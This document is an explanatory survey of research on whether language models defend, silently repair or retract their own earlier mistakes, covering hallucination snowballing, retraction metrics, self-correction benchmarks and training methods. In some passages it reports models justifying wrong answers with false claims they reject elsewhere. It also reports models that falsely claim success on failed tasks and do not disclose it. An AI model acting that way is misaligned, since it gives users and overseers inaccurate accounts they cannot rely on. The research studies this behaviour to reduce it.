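# Defending or Admitting Earlier Mistakes: Doubling Down and Unprompted Self-Correction in Language Models

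## What a model can do after making a mistake

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It cannot delete what it has written, so when it makes a mistake, it can only respond in the text that follows. It may stand by the error, or it may correct it with or without telling the reader.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, whether 9677 is prime. GPT-4 said no, claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is 9685, and 9677 is prime. In a separate conversation, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677, so ignorance doesn't explain the false multiplication.

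Suppose a model has wrongly begun its answer with "No, 9677 is not prime". It can defend the claim, as GPT-4 did by factoring 9677 as 13 × 745. It can also build on the claim. If the user wants the prime factors, for example, it might list 5, 13 and 149 (745 is 5 × 149), and the whole list would be wrong as a result. "Doubling down" covers both responses. Zhang and colleagues call it hallucination snowballing when the model adds claims that it rejects if asked about them separately, as with the factor 13.

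The model can also abandon its first answer. In a silent repair, it works through the divisions and ends with "so 9677 is prime", without mentioning the "No" at the top. In a retraction, it writes that its earlier answer was wrong. It may stop there, which leaves open whether 9677 is prime, because ruling out 13 leaves 24 other primes below 98 that might divide it. The fifth possibility is to retract and repair: the model withdraws the "No", tries the remaining divisors and reports that the number is prime. Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 acknowledge a mistake and revise its answer in a limited number of cases.

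A test that scores only the final answer gives the same score to a model that corrects its mistake silently and one that acknowledges it. It also gives zero both to a model that retracts a wrong answer without replacing it and to one that confidently states a false answer. The retraction is much more useful to someone relying on the answer, because it warns them not to trust it.

### How a model writes and how it learns

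The unit of writing is the token, a word or a fragment of one. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, appends it, and feeds the longer text back in for the next step. If x is the user's question and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the answer, then at step t the model computes

P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

A setting called temperature controls how the software picks tokens. At 0, the software always picks the most probable token, and at higher values it picks less probable ones more often.

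Once the software has picked "No" as y₁, that "No" is to the right of the bar with the question, so it is part of the input for every later token. When Zhang and colleagues asked about 13 in a new session, the input didn't include the "No". This is how the same model can assert a factorisation in one session and reject it in another.

Many recent models, called reasoning models, write a long reasoning trace before the final answer. The trace consists of ordinary tokens, and the model computes the answer from them, so an error in the trace can reach the answer. But the model can also reconsider before the answer begins. Yang and Jia (2025) note in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* that reasoning models often write things like "Wait, no, that's not right", where "Wait" is a correction marker. They left these models out of their study, partly because the models also explore alternatives redundantly.

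If a model gets a figure wrong and corrects it in its trace, the user loses nothing as long as the final answer gives only the right figure. But the user needs to know about the mistake if the model was working as an agent, a system that acts through software tools, and had already emailed the wrong figure to a client.

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then adjust its behaviour with further training. In supervised fine-tuning, they give it example responses to imitate, and training raises the probability of the tokens in those examples. Zhang and colleagues suggested using examples that contain a question, a wrong solution, a phrase such as "Sorry, that was incorrect" and then the right solution. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own attempts, a scoring rule gives each a reward, and training makes the kinds of attempt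 that score better more likely. When the reward depends only on the final result, the method is called outcome-only reinforcement learning.

In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model to report when its attempt at a task had failed, then trained it with reinforcement learning. The main task was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine four given numbers, each exactly once, to reach a target. The reinforcement learning rewarded only reaching the target, so it did not directly favour admitting a failure over falsely claiming success. Across 20 repetitions of this training, the models ended up similarly good at the puzzle but differed widely in how often they disclosed a failure.

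### Noticing, locating, saying so and fixing

Retracting and repairing an error takes at least four skills: noticing that something is wrong, locating the error, admitting it, and producing a better answer. A model can have one of these skills without having the next.

A model can notice that a solution contains a mistake without being able to find it. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions written by Google's PaLM 2, with the first wrong step marked in each, and asked five models to find that step. On multi-step arithmetic, GPT-4-Turbo, going through the solutions step by step, gave the right location (or correctly reported no mistake) 43% of the time. It was better at judging whether the final answer was wrong, with a weighted F1 score of 86. This measure penalises both missed errors and false alarms, and always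 answering "wrong" would score 78. The margin over that baseline is modest, and the F1 score and the 43% are on different scales, but the model evidently noticed more errors than it could locate. These models are old, but *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) also reports that models have trouble finding the first wrong step in a student's solution, even when the prompt includes a reference solution.

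When an answer is a single name, the model doesn't need to find where the mistake is, only to admit it. Yang and Jia asked models to name, for example, a politician born in New York City. They kept the wrong answers that the model itself could refute. A model might name Hillary Clinton, for instance, but give a different birthplace when asked directly where she was born. When they had the model continue writing after the wrong name, it usually didn't retract it. Something similar seems to happen inside reasoning models. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes internal signals of whether an answer is correct, which the models don't reliably use to check themselves early on.

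A model can admit a mistake without fixing it. Before reinforcement learning, the model that Feng and colleagues fine-tuned acknowledged roughly two thirds of its failed attempts at Countdown puzzles. In those cases, the user knew the puzzle was unsolved.

Knowing where the error is does not ensure a repair either. Tyen and colleagues told PaLM 2 which step was its first wrong one and had it rewrite the solution from there. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. The location helped, since restarting from a randomly chosen step corrected only 5% to 22%.

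A model can fix a mistake without noticing it. In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) had Mistral-7B revise its own text over five rounds to make it less toxic. Its toxicity score fell from 0.053 to 0.043 with instructions alone and to 0.022 with feedback from another model. They then picked two versions at random from the same run of revisions and asked the model which was less toxic. It chose correctly less often than its revisions had reduced toxicity. The gap is only limited evidence, because the two versions may be nearly alike, which would make choosing harder than revising. But it does suggest that a model can follow an instruction to improve a text without being able to tell that the text got better.

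### Correction on request

Most early research on self-correction studied models that had been asked to check their work. Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023) surveyed correction methods in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* and sorted them by whether correction happens during training, while the model is generating, or after it has finished. A critic diagnoses the output and a refiner rewrites it. The feedback may come from the model itself or from an outside source, such as a program that runs the model's code and returns the error message.

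In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could correct their answers without outside feedback. They prompted each model to answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again in light of the review. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after a second. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. They ran GPT-4 on only 200 questions per set, so its first drop on GSM8K amounts to eight answers, but all four models they tested lost accuracy on both sets.

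Earlier work had reported gains on these same benchmarks. Huang and colleagues attributed them to using the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Only wrong answers went on to review, so review could not turn a right answer into a wrong one. GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with this help, but fell to 74.7% after two rounds without it. Another reported gain disappeared when Huang and colleagues moved instructions from the review prompt to the first prompt, where they belonged.

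Their explanation was that the models could not judge their own answers. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and when it changed one, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a wrong one. The wording of the request also affected accuracy. A prompt to "report any serious problems you find", which hints that there are some, lowered GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy from 91.5% to 88.0%, whereas a prompt to verify the answer and explain lowered it by half a point.

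The unqualified "cannot" in that title no longer holds. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, again without outside feedback, and found a gain on every benchmark when results were pooled across models. The largest gain came on SAT problems, where a model must assign true or false to each variable so that a logical formula comes out true. Such an assignment is hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% and DeepSeek V3.1 from 78.6% to 92.7%, and no model changed a right answer to a wrong one in more than 2.1% of cases. On some other tasks, Haiku still did worse after revising. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it corrected 12.75% of its answers and turned 13.25% from right to wrong. In the word game Codenames, it replaced its first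 clue on about 99% of turns and did worse as a result.

Results are similar for stronger models making harder judgements. In *Sci∏vot*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) took 248 decisions from real research projects and asked five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, to choose between an AI agent's original plan and a senior researcher's replacement. The models then reconsidered twice, with no hint whether they had been right. The first review repaired 422 choices and introduced 302 new errors; the second repaired 264 and introduced 305. Average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 44.0% after the first review, then fell to 42.3% after the second. The benchmark keeps mainly cases on which model responses had varied, so these rates do not carry over to research decisions in general. Still, review appears to help when the model can test an answer against explicit conditions, rather than relying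 on the same judgement that produced the answer.

A request to check also prompts the model to look for a mistake, and users who don't suspect one won't make that request. For this reason, Yang and Jia use "retraction" only when a model takes back an answer spontaneously and immediately, whether or not it then gives the right one.

### Retraction recall and precision

Unprompted reconsideration can throw away a right answer as well. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) describes R1-32B, a reasoning model, on a competition problem in combinatorics. With 4,000 tokens to work in, it answered 220, which was correct. With 8,000 it wrote "Wait, I should double-check", decided that it had overcounted, and finished on 198. In a hand-checked sample of 80 cases where extra room turned a right answer into a wrong one, 54 involved this sort of explicit abandonment. So a measure of how well a model takes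 back its mistakes has to count the false alarms too, and Yang and Jia use a pair of scores:

retraction recall = wrong answers retracted ÷ all wrong answers

retraction precision = wrong answers retracted ÷ all answers retracted

Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, then retracts 20 of the wrong and 5 of the right. Its recall, the share of wrong answers it retracts, is 20 ÷ 100, or 20%. Its precision, the share of its retractions that are of wrong answers, is 20 ÷ 25, or 80%. Either score alone is easy to inflate. A model that retracted every answer would have 100% recall but 50% precision.

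Precision also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers in the test. If the same model had given 900 right answers instead of 100 and retracted them at the same rate, it would have retracted 45 of them, and its precision would have fallen to 20 ÷ 65, or about 31%. The number of right answers doesn't affect recall, but the choice of which wrong answers to count does. Yang and Jia counted only wrong answers that the model could refute when asked, so missing knowledge can't explain low recall on their tests. It could explain low recall on a test that counted every wrong answer. Neither score gives credit for silent repairs.

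## Why an early mistake tends to shape what follows

GPT-4 wrongly answered "No" when asked whether a number was prime, then justified the answer with a false factorisation. Zhang and colleagues trace both errors to the order in which a model writes. English speakers usually say yes or no before they explain, and models do the same. GPT-4's first token was "Yes" or "No" on 95.67% of their questions, and ChatGPT's on 98.40%. The questions take more steps to work out than a model can perform while producing one token, so the model answers before it has done the work and is sometimes wrong. To be coherent, the text after a "No" has to justify it, and if the number is in fact prime, any factorisation the model offers will be false.

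### What one token can compute

The claim that one token is too few has a mathematical basis. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Each layer does a great deal in parallel, but a hard question gets no more layers than an easy one. William Merrill, a co-author of the snowballing paper, and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with limited numerical precision can solve, in one generation step, only problems in a class called TC⁰, which are roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve however large the input gets.

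One set of Zhang and colleagues' questions lists 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asks whether a traveller can get from one city to another. Computer scientists call this problem graph connectivity. The obvious method is to follow the flights one after another, which can take more steps on a bigger map. Graph connectivity is also at least as hard as every other problem that a computer can solve with very little working memory. If a fixed-depth circuit could solve it, such circuits could solve all of those problems in a fixed number of parallel rounds, including many that seem to require working step by step. Almost nobody expects this, but nobody has ruled it out, so the result holds only "unless standard conjectures fail".

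The argument is weaker for prime numbers. A one-step method for testing primes would show that the task takes very little memory, which nobody has proved but would be less surprising. The argument doesn't cover the third set of questions, about whether any US senator represented a given state and attended a given college. Zhang and colleagues also note that the limit applies only above a certain level of difficulty, and the proof doesn't establish whether 14 cities is above it. So the theory makes a wrong first token likely on these questions, but not unavoidable.

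Models also make first errors that don't involve long computations, such as giving a wrong birthday. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) attributes errors to fitting a model to the distribution of text. On this view, writing one word at a time matters no more for a model than for a human speaker. The two explanations can both be right because they answer different questions.

The limit on what a model can compute in one token explains why GPT-4 wrongly answered "No" when asked whether 9677 is prime, but not why it then defended the answer by claiming that 9677 is 13 × 745. After the "No", every further token brings another pass through the layers, and the model can write down intermediate results. GPT-4 could check whether 13 divides 9677, as it showed in a separate conversation. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that it defends the answer because training teaches models to continue a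 text consistently with what is already there. They found that a prompt to reason step by step, which delays the answer, removed most of the errors, but most of GPT-4's remaining errors still came with claims that it rejected elsewhere.

### A calculation of error and recovery

A simple model shows how much depends on taking mistakes back. It is an illustration with invented rates, and nobody measured them. Suppose that at each step a line of reasoning is either on track or off it. A step on track goes wrong with chance e, and a step off track recovers with chance r. If c(t) is the share of answers on track after t steps, then

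c(t+1) = c(t)(1 − e) + (1 − c(t))r.

The first term counts the answers that stay right and the second those that recover. The share stops changing when the losses, c·e, equal the gains, (1 − c)·r, which gives c = r/(e + r). From a correct start, the share after t steps is

c(t) = r/(e + r) + (1 − e − r)ᵗ × e/(e + r).

With an error chance of 2% per step, the results are:

| Recovery chance r | On track after 10 steps | After 50 steps | In the long run |
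|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 36% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 83% | 56% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 91% | 91% |
| 0.2 for one step after the error, then 0 | 85% | 45% | 0% |

In the first three rows, r is the same however long ago the mistake happened. With snowballing, r falls once the model commits to the mistake. The last row represents this crudely by giving the model one chance to recover. If it misses that chance, it writes a claim supporting the mistake and never corrects it. A model that seems to recover well, judged by the first step after a mistake, ends up much closer to one that never recovers.

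Constant rates can be a fair approximation in other settings. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same equation for models that are asked the same question repeatedly. Their two rates are the chance that a model keeps a right answer (1 − e) and the chance that it corrects a wrong one (r). They estimated both from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions were close to the measured accuracy across eight models and eight datasets. But in each round the model saw only its latest answer, whereas in one long answer an early mistake stays in the input along with any later text that justifies it. Yang and colleagues leave open how accuracy develops in long reasoning.

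A falling r doesn't prove commitment. Some mistakes are easier to fix than others, and if models fix the easy ones first, the average r will drop anyway because the remaining mistakes are stubborn. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models corrected their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. Its Error Depth Hypothesis proposes a similar difference between models, in which stronger models make "deeper" errors that resist correction. In the case of snowballing, the false claims were easy to reject in a new conversation, which counts against this explanation. But the new conversation differs in more than the missing "No", because it also contains a direct question about the doubtful claim.

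### The spectral account

A cleaner comparison keeps the error the same and changes only whose turn it appears in. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, wrote identical mistakes into either the user's message or the model's own turn and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. His "self-correction blind spot" is

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message).

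If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in user messages but only 20% of those in its own turn, its blind spot is 75%, because its recovery rate is 75% lower there. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 non-reasoning models.

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) claim to prove why this happens. They start from the residual stream, the list of numbers that a transformer updates as it processes text. A small disturbance to the stream's state at one step, hₜ₋₁, changes the next state, hₜ. The matrix Jₜ, the derivative of hₜ with respect to hₜ₋₁, gives the size and direction of that change. Multiplying these matrices over T steps gives an operator F that turns a disturbance at the start into its effect at the end. The spectral radius of F, written ρ, is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If F is applied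 repeatedly, disturbances die out when ρ is below 1, and some grow when ρ is above 1.

Petrova and Vejsiu's main theorem is that a model has the blind spot if and only if ρ ≥ 1. They assume that the matrices Jₜ have a common upper bound, that the largest eigenvalue occurs only once, and that the state follows the rule hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + f(hₜ₋₁, earlier tokens). The last assumption is the most doubtful. In a transformer, the residual stream runs up through the layers at a single token's position, and attention carries information from one position to another. Petrova and Vejsiu write the rule as if the stream ran from token to token, and justify this by saying that all transformers work this way.

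A larger gap in the proof is that nothing in the mathematics connects the growth of an error's effect with failure to detect the error. If ρ ≥ 1, they argue, the effect grows until the model is at least as confident in the wrong continuation as in the right one, so it can't detect the error. But a larger effect could just as well be easier to notice, and the proof itself describes the shift in the model's predictions as "exceeding the detection threshold". If ρ < 1, the effect fades, and they conclude that the model can now find and revise the error, although a faded effect should be harder to find. Fading would at most stop the error from affecting later text, without making the model withdraw anything.

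The theorem also doesn't explain why models treat their own errors differently from other people's. Petrova and Vejsiu treat an error in the user's message as a fixed token and the model's own error as a disturbance in the residual stream. But the model also reads its own earlier words as fixed tokens. In Tsui's test, he inserted the error in both conditions and changed only the label saying whose turn it was, so a theory of what happens when a model generates an error can't explain the gap he found.

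According to Petrova and Vejsiu's second theorem, a correction marker works if and only if it changes the residual stream by a relative amount greater than (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). Their proof derives the opposite inequality, that the change must be smaller, and then reverses it. When ρ is 1 or more, which is exactly when their first theorem predicts a blind spot, the threshold is zero or negative, so any marker should work. Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold "vacuous" there and say that reinforcement learning must lower ρ first. Yet Tsui cut the blind spot by 89.3% by appending "Wait", with no training. To reproduce his result, they set ρ to 0.95, where their first theorem predicts no blind spot.

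The experiments add little support. Petrova and Vejsiu estimated ρ for four language models:

| Model | Estimated ρ | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.31 | 64.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.22 | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 0.81 | 9.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.74 | 7.4% |

The theorem correctly predicts which models have a blind spot, but the same split separates ordinary models from reasoning models, so any other difference between those two groups would fit equally well. The paper reports that predictions match measured rates to within 3.2 percentage points, but that figure comes from a line fitted to the data afterwards. The theorem itself predicts only whether a blind spot exists. The main results also give an average blind spot of 64.5% "across the four backbones", but these four average about 36%, and 64.5% is Tsui's average for his 14 models. Until someone reproduces the measurements,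 the paper is best read as a conjecture about what to measure. It doesn't explain why producing a token would make its error harder to detect.

### Imitation of polished text

A simpler explanation is that models learned from text in which writers rarely take anything back. An author who notices a mistake usually deletes it before publishing, so the mistakes left in finished text are mostly ones the author missed, and the text that follows builds on them. A model that predicts such text well will also build on its own mistakes.

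Whether a model recovers from a mistake depends on whether its training text contains recoveries. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, trained two small models from scratch on 500,000 Countdown puzzles. One saw only the shortest correct solutions, and the other saw searches written out in full, with wrong turns and returns to earlier positions. Although only about 57% of those searches reached the target, the second model solved 51.27% of new puzzles and the first 25.73%. Part of the gain must come from making several tries within one answer, which the first model never learned to do because its training text had no examples of it. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports a similar result for school-type mathematics. Including mistakes and their corrections in the training text raised accuracy from 78% to 95% on one set of problems, while letting a model trained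 on error-free solutions retry a step whenever the software detected an error raised it only to 80%.

Tsui extends the argument to later training. The people who write example answers and rate responses prefer polished ones, and datasets generated by other models reflect that preference. He found almost no correction markers in the ordinary fine-tuning sets he examined.

*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), also using Countdown, points out that a model trained to predict search traces learns to make mistakes as well as to fix them. Learning from examples of correction may also not help a model correct its own errors. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted artificial errors into reasoning and trained models to recognise and correct them. Performance on simple tasks did not improve significantly, and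 even when a model caught its own error, it often repeated it. The researchers attribute this to differences between the artificial errors and those models really make. So even if imitation explains why retractions are rare, training on just any retractions won't necessarily make them common.

The accounts overlap, since a preference for coherence is itself something a model learns from text, but they predict different things:

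- If commitment is what matters, r should fall as the model writes more in support of its mistake, and a wrong answer with nothing after it should be the easiest to withdraw. The account has less to say about the blind spot, because the error is in the input whoever's turn it is in.
- If imitation is what matters, the blind spot is what one would expect, because people in written conversations correct each other much more often than themselves. Retraction should also become more common after training on text that contains it, and "Wait" should help because writers use it before reconsidering.
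- If the spectral account were right, the size of a marker's effect on the residual stream would matter and its meaning would not.

A result from Tsui bears on the last prediction. When he altered the activations of two models so that an error in their own turn looked more like one in a user's message, the models corrected more errors. Changes of the same size in a random direction generally did little.

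## Experiments that test a model on mistakes it made itself

Zhang and colleagues tested every wrong answer the way they tested the one about 13 and 9677. They took the supporting claim from the model's explanation and asked the same model about it in a new session. If the model rejected the claim there, they counted the claim as snowballed. If it accepted the claim again, it may have made the error because it didn't know the fact.

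A follow-up question in the same conversation would be a weaker test, because Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models rate the same work more favourably when it appears as their own earlier output. The effect was largest when the model had actually produced the work.

### The 2023 snowballing study

Zhang and colleagues wrote 500 yes/no questions of each of three kinds:

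- Is this number prime? They picked primes at random between 1,000 and 20,000, so the right answer was always "Yes".
- Did any US senator represent this state and attend this college? They paired the states with 12 colleges and removed the pairs for which such a senator existed, so the right answer was always "No".
- Can a traveller get from this city to that one on these 12 flights? The right answer was again always "No". The starting city always had a flight out and the destination a flight in, so looking at those two cities alone wouldn't settle the question.

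Because the correct answer was fixed, a wrong reply would come with a particular kind of claim that the researchers could check: a factorisation, a senator's name or a flight that wasn't on the list.

The experiments used ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 at temperature 0. Both models almost always answered before they explained, and they justified every wrong answer. GPT-4 once claimed that John P. Hale was a senator for New Hampshire who had studied at the University of Pennsylvania. In a new session, it confirmed that Hale was a senator for New Hampshire but said he had studied at Bowdoin.

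The table shows how many of the 500 answers in each set were wrong and in how many of those cases the model rejected its own supporting claim in the new session.

| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong | ChatGPT: claim rejected | GPT-4: wrong | GPT-4: claim rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 339 | 125 (37%) | 374 | 346 (93%) |
| Senators | 153 | 98 (64%) | 435 | 323 (74%) |
| Flights | 410 | 396 (97%) | 442 | 417 (94%) |

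Averaged over the three sets, Zhang and colleagues report that ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 87%. (For ChatGPT on senators they print 68.6%, which doesn't match their own count of 98 out of 153. Correcting it would lower the 67% by about a point and a half.)

The averages combine sets with very different results. ChatGPT accepted nearly two thirds of its false factorisations a second time, so its errors on primes could mostly come from a lack of knowledge. The flight questions included the list of flights, and both models rejected almost all the flights they had invented. GPT-4 gave more wrong answers than ChatGPT on every set, although it was the stronger model by most accounts and better at recognising its false claims overall.

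When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, GPT-4's wrong answers fell from 1,251 out of 1,500 to 58, and ChatGPT's fell from 902 to 141. Neither model got any senator question wrong. But in 55 of GPT-4's 58 remaining errors (about 95%), the model still relied on a claim that it rejected in a new session. The prompt therefore made GPT-4's initial errors much rarer, which cut snowballed errors from 72% of all questions to under 4%, but it didn't make the model better at avoiding false claims after an initial error.

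The errors that remained with this prompt show that snowballing can happen without a premature "Yes" or "No". In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote at its third step that three flights left a city, when there were only two. At the next step it chose the nonexistent flight as the only promising one. It had not yet answered the question, and the mistake it built on was a detail in its own reasoning.

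A higher temperature barely helped. At 0.9, GPT-4 still got 81.7% of the questions wrong, against 83.4% at temperature 0, and it recognised 85% of its false claims instead of 87%. Picking tokens more randomly can help only if the model gives the right opening a fair probability. Beam search, which develops several candidate answers in parallel and keeps the most probable, might have led to an answer with a better opening. Zhang and colleagues couldn't try it because OpenAI's interface didn't offer it.

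### What a single right answer hides

Because all the questions in a set have the same right answer, the error rates are a poor measure of how well the models can solve such problems. A program that always printed "Yes" would score 100% on the primes, and one that always printed "No" would score zero. GPT-4 got a quarter of them right, which is worse than chance and suggests a lean towards "No". The set contains no composite numbers, so nobody can tell how much of the result comes from that lean. The 83% therefore doesn't show how often GPT-4 got questions of this type wrong in general.

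The questions in the new session have the same weakness, because Zhang and colleagues asked about claims that had supported a wrong answer. For a prime number, the right reply to questions such as "Is 9791 divisible by 13?" is always "No". A model that answered "No" to every question about numbers would get all the primes wrong and would then get credit for recognising all its false factors. This design therefore can't show whether GPT-4's 346 rejections out of 374 came from knowledge or from such a habit. Including some true factors would have shown whether GPT-4 could tell them from false ones.

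The flight and senator sets are more convincing because a fixed preference for one word can't explain both the wrong first answer, "Yes", and the right reply about the false claim, "No". In the Hale case, GPT-4 also accepted the true half of its claim, rejected the false half and supplied the correct college.

Even a sound rejection shows only that the model could judge the claim when asked about it directly. Checking a proposed factor takes one division, but a model that has just written "No, 9791 is not prime" has to come up with a factor that doesn't exist. The test doesn't measure how easily the model could have used its knowledge at that point in its answer.

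### The same test on reasoning traces

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated the fresh-session test on longer pieces of reasoning in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*. They used two small models with 4 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the ordinary Instruct version and the Thinking version, which is a reasoning model. Each worked on 2,500 problems. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, served as the judge and did the following:

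1. It checked whether the final answer was right.
2. If not, it found the faulty step in the reasoning and decided whether the step conflicted with the context or stated a false fact.
3. If the fact was false, it rewrote that fact as a question that made sense by itself.

The small model then answered that question without its earlier reasoning in the input. Hu and colleagues classed the original mistake as a "context-sensitive factual hallucination" if the model answered correctly, and as a gap in knowledge if it didn't.

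Nearly 70% of the wrong answers fell into the first group. The Thinking version had very few knowledge gaps, but many of its mistakes were still about facts it could state correctly in isolation. The paper gives a full breakdown for the Instruct version, a second from a different judge, and a third after the training described below.

| Outcome, as a share of all answers | Qwen3-235B as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge | After training (Qwen3-235B as judge) |
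|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66.32% | 64.40% | 72.24% |
| False fact, right in isolation | 22.76% | 21.00% | 16.90% |
| Conflict with the context | 7.12% | 10.20% | 7.68% |
| False fact, wrong in isolation | 3.80% | 4.40% | 3.18% |

Mistakes that disappear in isolation make up 68% of the wrong answers according to the first judge and 59% according to the second. They are the largest group either way.

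This is a broader category than snowballing. Zhang and colleagues examined claims that supported a wrong answer the model had already given. Hu and colleagues removed all of the preceding reasoning, whether or not it contained a mistake, so the model may have made its mistake in the middle of a long but correct derivation. Some of these mistakes may also have nothing to do with the context. A model that gets a certain multiplication right nine times out of ten will sometimes get it wrong across thousands of traces, and will usually be right when asked again. Having the model rewrite the same step with the context still in place would detect such cases, but the procedure doesn't do this. The judge also helps the small model by picking out the one fact that matters and phrasing it as a clear question.

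A further experiment supports the idea that surrounding text can disrupt a calculation the model is able to do. Qwen3-235B added on-topic conditions to mathematics problems that didn't affect the solution. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Instruct version's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 75.1% and the Thinking version's from 94.8% to 81.5%. The added text contained no errors and didn't come from the model under test, so the drop shows distraction rather than a tendency to stick to an earlier mistake.

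Hu and colleagues used the finding to design a training method. They started from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each problem several times, here eight. Attempt i, with reward Rᵢ, gets the score

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes attempts with a positive score more likely and those with a negative score less likely. Every step in an attempt shares the same score, so training reinforces a false step in a successful attempt as much as the correct ones.

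In the new method, SSC-GRPO, the model compares each step with its other attempts at the same problem. A step gains a point for every attempt that implies it and loses one for every attempt that contradicts it. Successful attempts count four times as much as failed ones. If z is the number of standard deviations by which a step's total lies above the average of its own attempt, the step's weight is

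w = 1 + 0.05z if Aᵢ is positive, and 1 − 0.05z if Aᵢ is negative,

with limits at 0.8 and 1.2. Training then uses w × Aᵢ in place of Aᵢ. For a step that disagrees with the other attempts, at z = −2, this means 90% of the usual credit in a successful attempt and 110% of the usual blame in a failed one. If the model knows a fact, most of its attempts should get it right, and a slip will stand out without any outside source to check against.

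After this training, mistakes about facts the model knew in isolation fell from 22.76% to 16.90% of all answers. It is unclear how much of this drop came from the step weights, because the breakdown compares the trained model only with the untrained one, and ordinary GRPO also raises accuracy. On seven benchmarks of mathematics and factual accuracy, the Instruct version averaged 57.75% without training, 64.27% after ordinary GRPO and 65.99% after SSC-GRPO. The weights thus account for about a fifth of the gain and add roughly 40% to the computing time. The method is also meant to prevent mistakes, and doesn't directly reward the model for withdrawing one it has already written.

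Both models are very small by current standards, and the GPT-4 experiments date from 2023. Neither study shows how often the strongest models of 2026 make claims that they would reject in a new session.

### Errors that follow errors in long answers

A different approach is to let a model write a long factual answer and see whether one false claim makes the next more likely. Chakrabarti (2026) did this in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, a single-author preprint, by checking each claim in a long answer against the web. For two neighbouring claims, the measure is

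relative risk = P(next claim unsupported | this one unsupported) ÷ P(next claim unsupported | this one supported).

A value of 1 would mean that an error doesn't make another more likely. Across the Qwen3 family, the value rose from 1.08 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 1.71 for the 8-billion-parameter model, while the chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 0.74 to 0.29. Multiplying the two gives the chance after an unsupported claim, about 0.80 for the smallest model and 0.50 for the largest. The largest model therefore makes fewer errors in either case, but a first error raises its risk of another by about 21 percentage points, compared with 6 for the smallest.

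Chakrabarti concludes that "bigger language models are less reliable", but this holds only relative to each model's initial error rate. On LongFact++, a benchmark of long factual answers, the fitted error rate of Qwen3-32B starts at 11.1% and rises by 152.8%, to about 28%, by the end of the answer. The 0.6-billion-parameter model starts at 63.0% and ends near 72%. The larger model's error rate grows faster, but at the end of the answer it is still less than half the small model's rate at the start.

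Errors can also cluster without one causing another. A model may make several false claims in a row about an obscure musician simply because it knows little about her. Chakrabarti tried to allow for this by looking only at answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained. This excludes answers that are wrong from start to finish, but errors could still cluster in the harder part of a single biography. Testing the later claims in a fresh session would help separate the two explanations, but the study didn't do this.

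In one intervention, a stronger model scored the smaller model's possible next tokens at risky points in an answer. The software then shifted probability away from tokens on which the two models' disagreement was unusually large or small, while keeping their average disagreement the same. With the best setting for each model, unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models from three families. Intervening only between an unsupported claim and the next claim also prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors. This is evidence that what happens just after an error affects later claims. However, the stronger model's scores influence every adjusted choice, so the experiment doesn't show that the smaller model could have avoided the errors by itself.

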